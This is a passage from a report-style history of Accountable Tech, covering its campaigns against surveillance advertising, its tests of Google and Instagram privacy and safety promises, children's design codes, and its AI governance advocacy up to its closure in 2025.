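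The evidence about publishers was also mixed. The FTC later cited research suggesting that adverts matched to a page's content may be as cost-effective as targeted ones. Consumers' preferences are unclear too. The IAB took the 0.23% opt-out rate as a sign that consumers accepted targeting, but the rate would be just as low if most people never found the setting.

Law professor Jane Bambauer and three colleagues made a more restrained criticism in *Re: Accountable Tech Petition for Rulemaking to Prohibit Tailored Advertising* (Cooper, Bambauer and colleagues, 2022). They doubted that Congress had given the FTC the power to write competition rules at all. They added that the agency could already act against any targeting that harmed competition, that courts were unlikely to accept such a sharp break with earlier competition law, and that free content was worth far more to consumers than the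 privacy they lost. A rule would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which gives advertising some protection. Under the test the IAB set out, a restriction must directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. A complete ban was especially vulnerable on the second requirement, which made Accountable Tech's argument that nothing narrower would work even more important.

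The IAB also complained that the petition described Accountable Tech in one sentence and named none of its funders. Without offering evidence, it called the petition a stunt by the industry's competitors. Competitors did openly support the petition, and Accountable Tech's *Dozens of Key Stakeholders Formally Urge FTC to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022) lists DuckDuckGo, Proton and Neeva, which sold privacy as an alternative to Google, among the commenters. Neeva's founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, had run Google's advertising business, and wrote that the greatest obstacle for a new search company was getting access to customers.

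Most of the other supporters wrote about harms to people. The American Academy of Pediatrics said that platforms designed to maximise engagement worked against families, and Amnesty International objected to mass tracking as a violation of human rights. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against addictive design, made the strongest practical case for a broad ban, arguing that companies change their products quickly enough to evade rules aimed at individual harms. More than 2,000 members of the public also wrote in support. But much of what supporters wrote fitted the FTC's consumer protection powers better than the competition theory Accountable Tech had chosen, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) used this to describe the petition as a request for "privacy rules under another name".

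Some people who supported the cause had doubts about banning surveillance advertising. New America's *We Need to Rein In Surveillance Advertising* reports a concern that a ban would make it harder for grassroots organisations and local candidates to reach voters of colour. Accountable Tech had itself relied on ad targeting to reach Facebook employees, so it knew how useful targeting could be to a small campaign.

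### What the FTC did with it

On 11 August 2022 the FTC voted 3–2 to begin exploring rules on "commercial surveillance", as reported in Sidley's *FTC ANPR Notice Explores Wide Ranging Topics for Privacy and Cybersecurity Rulemaking* (2022). It published an advance notice, in which an agency asks questions without yet proposing a rule. The notice covered far more than advertising, including data security, discrimination by automated systems and the monitoring of workers.

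The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) was based on the agency's power over unfair or deceptive practices, the slower route that the group had tried to avoid. In a footnote, the FTC said that the petition's concerns overlapped with its own, and that some of the petition's supporters, including Consumer Reports and the privacy group EPIC, had urged it to use its consumer protection powers as well. It therefore added questions about harm to competition and kept open the possibility of proposing competition rules directly. These questions were a documented effect of the petition on a federal agency, which the group could not show for most of its company campaigns, but the FTC had not adopted the ban.

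In Accountable Tech's response (2022), Lehrich called the notice "a critical first step". More than 1,200 organisations, companies, researchers and others replied to the FTC, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Record Set*, but the FTC had proposed no rule by the time the administration changed in January 2025. The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed a "potential" surveillance rule among the agency's current work affecting small businesses, but the corresponding list in its *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) omits it. Under its new leadership, the agency said in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) that its job was to enforce laws, "not to make the rules".

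The proposed ban on surveillance advertising faced a legal obstacle as well as the election. In 2024 the FTC used its competition power to ban most non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival employer. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, holding that the agency had no authority to write substantive competition rules. The FTC stopped defending it in September 2025 and formally removed it the following February. The advertising ban would have rested on the same authority, so even a willing FTC might well have lost in court. The ruling supported critics' doubts about the legal theory, but their forecasts of economic ruin were never tested.

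### Testing companies' promises

The group also tested whether companies were keeping their promises. These tests were much cheaper than a rulemaking, and they could support legal action without a new rule because regulators can already treat a broken promise as deception.

Google was an early subject of Accountable Tech's product tests. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, Google promised to delete visits to abortion clinics from users' location history soon after they happened. Campaigners feared that prosecutors would demand such records in states that banned abortion. Accountable Tech ran an experiment and reported that Google was still keeping location data and searches for clinics, contrary to its pledge. The complaint about location was fair, but Google had promised to delete only recorded visits, not searches.

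In May 2023 the group flew a banner reading "Protect Abortion Privacy" over Google's outdoor developer conference while the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was giving the opening speech. It later repeated the location test and found that Google had retained about half of the visits. Google rejected the criticism, saying that it deleted these visits when its systems identified the place. Visits could therefore be retained if the systems did not recognise a clinic, and users have no way of knowing when this happens. The test showed that the protection could fail, but it involved too few visits to give a reliable national rate.

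In December 2023, before the group published its repeat test, Google said that it would keep location history on users' own devices and, by default, delete it after three months instead of 18. Once the change took effect, Google would no longer hold a central store of these records for police to search. This addressed the danger better than recognising clinics one by one. Google had faced years of criticism over police demands for location data, so the group was at most one influence among several.

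In 2024 the group examined Meta's decision to stop recommending political posts by default on Instagram, though users could turn the recommendations back on in their settings. After organising an open letter against the policy from more than 200 creators, the group tracked five prominent accounts, including those of Hillary Clinton, the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, and found that their reach had fallen by an average of 65%. Five accounts cannot represent Instagram, and an account's reach also depends on the news and on what it posts. The group said that Meta was "silencing progressive voices", but without a comparison with conservative accounts, the figures could not show that the policy affected one side more than the other.

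Five young people working with Accountable Tech and Design It For Us tested Instagram's Teen Accounts, which have stricter settings for younger users, and encountered material that the settings were meant to keep out. Meta called the report, published in May 2025, flawed and said that the 61 posts it identified as sensitive made up less than 0.3% of what the testers had probably seen. That figure is compatible with Accountable Tech's conclusion, which was only that the accounts "do not always live up to Meta's promise", because a few failures are enough to establish this. A test with five people could not show how often an ordinary teenager would see such posts.

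### From Instagram for Kids to the design codes

Children's safety first became a major cause for Accountable Tech in March 2021, when the press revealed that Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. The group organised a coalition against it, collected more than 180,000 signatures and ran a national television advert about Facebook's internal research. Facebook paused the project that September.

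The group marks the campaign "Successful!" on its website. This is one of its stronger claims, because it opposed a specific product and the company paused it. But 44 attorneys general had also asked Facebook to abandon the plan in May, and the pause came within two weeks of press reports on leaked research showing that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

The next year the group joined a coalition supporting a design code, or Kids Code, for children's online safety and privacy in California. The law would require services likely to attract children to set privacy protections high by default and assess the risks of new features before releasing them. This would give minors some of the protection from data collection that the petition sought for everyone. The group also hoped that companies would find it easier to change their products for all users than for Californian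 children alone.

Accountable Tech's distinctive contribution was to help young people speak for the bill. In March 2022 it worked with two youth organisations, LOG OFF and Tech(nically) Politics, to create the Design It For Us campaign. The campaign later became a coalition led by two young advocates, Emma Lembke and Zamaan Qureshi. They could describe growing up on these services, which Washington professionals could not do convincingly. Although the coalition was youth-led, an established advocacy group had helped to design and launch it.

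California's legislature passed the bill unanimously, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued that December. It argued mainly that the state was pressuring companies to restrict lawful speech by making them judge which material might harm children. A federal judge blocked the whole law in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that the requirement to report on harmful content probably violated the First Amendment, but told the judge to reconsider much of the rest. She blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

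The group and Design It For Us rallied at the US Capitol in January 2024 as technology chief executives testified to the Senate. They also joined more than 50 organisations in a full-page New York Times advert demanding a vote on a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it 91–3 that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

The states moved faster. Accountable Tech and Design It For Us campaigned for the Maryland Kids Code, which Governor Wes Moore signed on 9 May 2024. The law took effect that October, and NetChoice sued over it in February 2025. Vermont enacted its own code in June 2025, to take effect in January 2027.

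## Taking on AI policy, then closing

Accountable Tech began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in the summer of 2023, while it was still campaigning for design codes. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and in September Congress held three AI hearings in one week. Lehrich conceded in an article excerpted as Accountable Tech's *Congress Has Found A New Silicon Valley Bogeyman* (2023) that the subject was "sucking up all of the oxygen" in Washington. Accountable Tech was a small group that worked by responding to the news, so it could hardly ignore AI.

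In an email to supporters the following May, Accountable Tech also warned that the country was about to "repeat the same mistakes we made with social media platforms". It had watched companies make promises under pressure and later drop them, and some of those companies were now leading AI developers. In October 2023, two months after the group published its main proposals, the Ford Foundation gave it a grant for organising around AI governance.

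### Zero Trust AI Governance

The group published those proposals, Zero Trust AI Governance, on 10 August 2023 with the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of AI companies, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). "Zero trust" is a computer security term for systems that check every user instead of assuming that anyone inside is safe. The next day, AI companies were due to let the public search their models for flaws at the DEF CON hacker convention, which they had agreed to do at the White House's urging. The three groups proposed binding rules instead of such voluntary exercises.

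The first of the three principles in Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) is to enforce existing laws immediately. Agencies could already apply civil rights law to employers who used software to discriminate. The groups praised the FTC for making companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data, and wanted competition authorities to pursue exclusive dealing in AI. They also argued that the law shielding platforms from liability for other people's posts should not protect companies whose own chatbots write something harmful. None of this required new legislation, but it depended on who ran the agencies.

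The second principle calls for "bright-line" rules, which make it easy to tell whether a company has broken them. The groups distrusted schemes built on audits, especially when companies audited themselves or hired the auditor. They proposed three sets of bans:

- Uses of AI: emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring, and fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers.
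- Uses of data: collecting sensitive data beyond what a requested service strictly needs, collecting biometric data in schools, workplaces, housing and hiring, and surveillance advertising.
- Uses of market power: dominant cloud companies owning or holding a stake in large commercial AI products, and dominant platforms favouring their own AI or exploiting business customers' private data to compete with them.

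The ban on surveillance advertising came from the group's earlier petition. The cloud ban was the most drastic proposal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, so under the ban Google would have had to separate its cloud business from its AI models, and Microsoft would have had to give up its stake in OpenAI. The groups cited similar separations in railways, banking and telecommunications. They did not explain how developers that relied on cloud companies for investment would replace that money.

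The third principle requires companies to prove at each stage of an AI system's life that it is not harmful. The groups compared this with drug approval, in which a company tests a drug in the laboratory and then in three phases of clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to allow it. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. The groups said they were "not necessarily" asking for an FDA for AI, and that AI regulation would have to be faster and more flexible.

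They mentioned software that screens job applicants as one product that would need its own tests. For a company that wanted to sell such software, the rules would work roughly like this:

1. **Design.** The company leaves out anything on the banned list. The software may rank applications for a manager, but it may not score applicants' facial expressions or make hiring decisions entirely by itself.
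2. **Development.** The company records the harms it can reasonably foresee, such as ranking disabled applicants lower, and how it plans to reduce them.
3. **Approval.** The company shows regulators that the software obeys the law and works as advertised. They may demand more tests or changes. Once they approve it, a public version of the documents goes into a federal database.
4. **Use.** Applicants learn that they are dealing with AI and get an explanation of the main factors it considers, along with any human alternative. Independent auditors with full access check its effects on civil rights and privacy every year, and the company must report serious risks quickly.

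Without such rules, a rejected applicant would usually have to suspect discrimination and then find evidence of it in a system that only the company can examine. The framework would require the company to produce evidence before any applicant used the system.

### Can a developer prove that a system is safe?

Screening software does one task, but people use general-purpose language models for almost anything, so no set of tests can show that such a model will never cause harm. A rule that strictly required such proof would keep all of these models off the market. Complying with a looser rule would still cost money, which large companies can spare more easily than their smaller rivals, so the groups could end up strengthening the companies they wanted to weaken. Delay also has drawbacks. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, called slowing AI a "form of murder", as Gill told supporters in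 October 2023. Andreessen argued that people would die whom AI could have saved.

Lehrich had answered the general version of this objection in the launch press release (Accountable Tech, 2023). He called it a "fiction" that AI was too complex and fast-moving to regulate, and argued that opaque systems with such large effects needed rules sooner. The framework also addresses the literal version by requiring companies to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" harms and allowing different tests for different systems.

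That makes the demand workable in principle, but the groups left open the hardest decision, which is how much remaining risk would be acceptable, and did not say which agency would make it. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefits outweigh them. Under the framework's third principle, companies would have to prove that their systems are "not harmful", a standard many useful drugs would fail, while elsewhere the text requires only that companies account for possible harms. The groups complained that complicated audit schemes overburden small businesses, yet proposed no exemption for small developers.

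The framework itself made limited use of audits. In an article republished by the AI Now Institute as *Big Tech moves fast, DC doesn't*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called audits "a fairly weak foundation" because poorly funded outsiders would have to police some of the world's richest companies. The framework therefore used independent audits to check systems after release, in addition to the bans and the approval process.

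Amba Kak, executive director of AI Now, which had co-published the framework, cited it when she testified to a House subcommittee that October. Other campaigners have since made similar demands. In 2026 Save the Children and an international coalition asked governments to require companies to show that AI systems affecting children are safe before selling them.

### The Senate's AI forums

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings on AI, called Insight Forums, with executives, researchers and advocates. On 12 September, the day before the first forum, Accountable Tech (2023) bought digital adverts on Capitol Hill and published a "Broken Promises Report" to persuade senators not to rely on companies' assurances.

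Its AI example was OpenAI, which in March had barred political campaigns from using ChatGPT to write material aimed at particular groups of voters. The Washington Post found that the company had failed to enforce the ban for months. The group's other main examples came from its work on platforms, including Google's promise about abortion clinics and Meta's cuts to its election teams. These examples gave the senators good reason to doubt the companies' word, but little guidance on which AI rules to write.

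A mobile billboard near the Capitol warned of AI's effect on the climate. The group's timeline dates it to December, but the photo caption in Accountable Tech's *Is Artificial Intelligence Worth The Craze For Luxury Brands?* (2024) gives 12 September. Accountable Tech and 23 other organisations also wrote to Schumer about the climate that month. They wanted AI companies to report the energy use and emissions of their models, from training to everyday queries, and to study whether AI was spreading climate disinformation. The letter, published by EPIC (2023), cites an estimate that training one OpenAI model took more energy than 120 American homes use in a year. That is very little beside the letter's figure of 15.5 terawatt-hours for Google's use in 2020. The stronger argument was that most companies disclosed less than Google, so nobody could check how fast the total was growing.

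In a separate letter, 20 groups asked Schumer to protect the health, safety and wages of the data workers who help train AI, according to Accountable Tech's *Schumer urged to prioritize worker rights in AI policy* (2023). Accountable Tech also endorsed the AI Labeling Act, a bill to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI.

Schumer and his colleagues published their "roadmap" in May 2024. It encouraged Senate committees to consider various laws and proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI. Schumer called it "balanced", and the technology industry welcomed it, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). In an Accountable Tech statement that day, Gill said the roadmap was concrete about the industry's priorities but "merely hand-waving" about inequality, elections and the climate. Within hours, the group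 had organised a discussion at the Senate with Cory Booker.

The following week the group and its allies published a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Accountable Tech later said it had written the report with 13 organisations, but the list of 13 contributors includes Accountable Tech, so there were 12 others. The report collects 206 sources under 11 subjects, from immigration to competition, and calls for enforceable laws on each.

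The authors complained that 41% of those at the forums were affiliated with the technology industry. That was a large minority, but their objection to the secrecy was stronger, because the public could not hear what anyone had told the senators. They also called it "futile" to analyse the roadmap in detail, so the committees that were supposed to turn it into bills received a long list of demands with no order of priority.

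Public Knowledge, another advocacy group, supported many of the report's goals but called the roadmap "an important step forward on bipartisan consensus". The shadow report got some press coverage, including from Axios (2024), but Congress passed no general AI law before its session ended in January 2025.

### California's veto and the deepfake campaign

The group had a better chance of winning a binding AI law in California. SB 1047, a state bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release and to hire outside auditors. Accountable Tech campaigned for the bill with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and recruited the actors Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

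SB 1047 fitted the framework's third principle, but it was a surprising cause for the group. The bill was mainly about future disasters, and a year earlier the group had accused industry leaders of having "played up" the danger of human extinction to delay action on present harms. The group evidently put that disagreement aside for a bill that gave developers duties before release.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The group said he "caved to Big Tech". Companies had lobbied against the bill, but Newsom also raised a substantive objection, that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Accountable Tech had itself argued that safety tests should depend on what a system is for.

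In its other AI campaign that year, the group went back to pressing social media companies. Elon Musk had shared a video in which AI imitated the voice of Vice President Kamala Harris, who was running for president. In response, Accountable Tech and 39 other organisations wrote to the companies about deepfakes, AI-made or altered recordings that show people saying or doing things they never did. Their demands, listed in Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024), were that platforms detect and prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates and election officials, leave obvious satire alone, label all political AI content and give researchers access to data.

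In October the group turned the demands into a public campaign, No Deepfakes for Democracy. Accountable Tech counted more than ten viral election deepfakes that had reached over 140 million viewers since January. The viewer count probably includes some people several times and doesn't measure whether anyone changed their vote. Gill was more cautious in Accountable Tech's *AI’s influence on election 2024* (2024), where she said AI was "mostly just turbocharging existing efforts" and making them cheaper.

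The group's timeline does not list any platform accepting the demands. In a fundraising email that year, Accountable Tech had already told supporters that companies would not make meaningful reforms "unless they're forced to", and that it was also working for state and federal laws on deepfakes.

### The AI moratorium and New York's RAISE Act

By 2025 the group depended heavily on state legislatures for binding rules. In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, known as the AI moratorium, to a large budget bill. The group urged its followers to call their representatives. On 4 June it launched a petition against the ban with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the consumer group Public Citizen.

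The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban. The petition was a small part of the opposition, which included Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, concluded from this in a letter to Schumer that August that the industry's campaign against regulation "can be countered when legislators from both parties come together".

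The group also supported New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. When the bill passed in June 2025, the group urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. She signed it in December after negotiating changes, by which time Accountable Tech had closed.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has opened registration for the companies it covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Developers do not need a regulator's approval before releasing a model, though they would under Zero Trust AI Governance.

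The dispute over state laws continued. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following April, 14 organisations wrote to Democratic members of Congress, asking them to reject endorsement by Leading the Future, an industry-backed election fund that wanted federal law to override state laws. Their letter included several concerns of Accountable Tech's old allies, from children's safety to workers' rights, as described in Tech Oversight Project's *Watchdogs, Children’s Online Safety Groups call out Leading the Future’s Trump connections* (2026).

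### How much of the work was about AI?

According to its own timeline, Accountable Tech did not shift from social media to AI. The timeline has 15 entries from August 2023, when the framework came out, to May 2025.

| Main subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI | 5 |
| Platforms' handling of elections and political content | 5 |
| Children's safety | 3 |
| Data privacy | 1 |
| The 2023 summit, on several subjects | 1 |

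The five AI entries in the timeline are the framework, the work around Schumer's forums, the response to his roadmap, SB 1047 and the deepfake campaign, which could equally count as platform work. The timeline stops before the moratorium petition and the RAISE Act. Adding those would bring the AI entries to seven of 17.

Accountable Tech took on AI but continued to work mostly on platforms. Dornbush listed the framework as one of five main achievements in 2023. Of the 15 formal statements in the group's newsroom from 2025, three were mainly about AI.

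### The closure

On 14 August 2025, six weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Accountable Tech (2025) announced on the social network Bluesky that it had "made the decision to wind down operations". It introduced its followers to Design It For Us on 22 August and posted its last thread on 28 August.

In *A message from Accountable Tech*, Gill wrote that the group was closing to focus its efforts on the youth coalition. She said it was doing this because young people, who had grown up with the companies' products, would be the ones to win the fight, "not because the fight is over". She named three achievements, none of which concerned AI: defining surveillance advertising, exposing Google's retention of abortion-related data and testing Instagram's Teen Accounts.

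Gill did not mention money, and she did not say how much funding or how many staff would move to the coalition. The North Fund's combined tax returns cannot show whether Accountable Tech was short of funds. The few traceable grants all date from 2023, and they do not show what other income the group had by 2025.

### The successor and the founders

In a December 2025 email, Design It For Us told supporters that it had become an independent organisation that year. The email listed the same New York post office box as Accountable Tech's old emails. According to InfluenceWatch, the coalition raises money from individual donations and grants, including a 2023 grant from a youth technology fund. That fund's backers included Omidyar Network, which had also supported Accountable Tech.

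The coalition credited its supporters with helping to pass three laws in 2025. One was Vermont's design code, and the other two dealt at least partly with AI. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act targets intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. California's SB 53, which followed the vetoed SB 1047, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Many other organisations supported these laws.

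Design It For Us also joined protests at an Apple store and Meta's New York office, published a "Declaration of Digital Rights" after touring university campuses, and trained young advocates through a State Organizing Academy. It described itself as the first American organisation to investigate Teen Accounts, but didn't mention that Accountable Tech had worked on the tests.

The founders' later work is harder to trace. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Nicole Gill* page still described her as Accountable Tech's executive director, almost a year after the group closed. Lehrich's biography on the same site mainly covers his earlier career.
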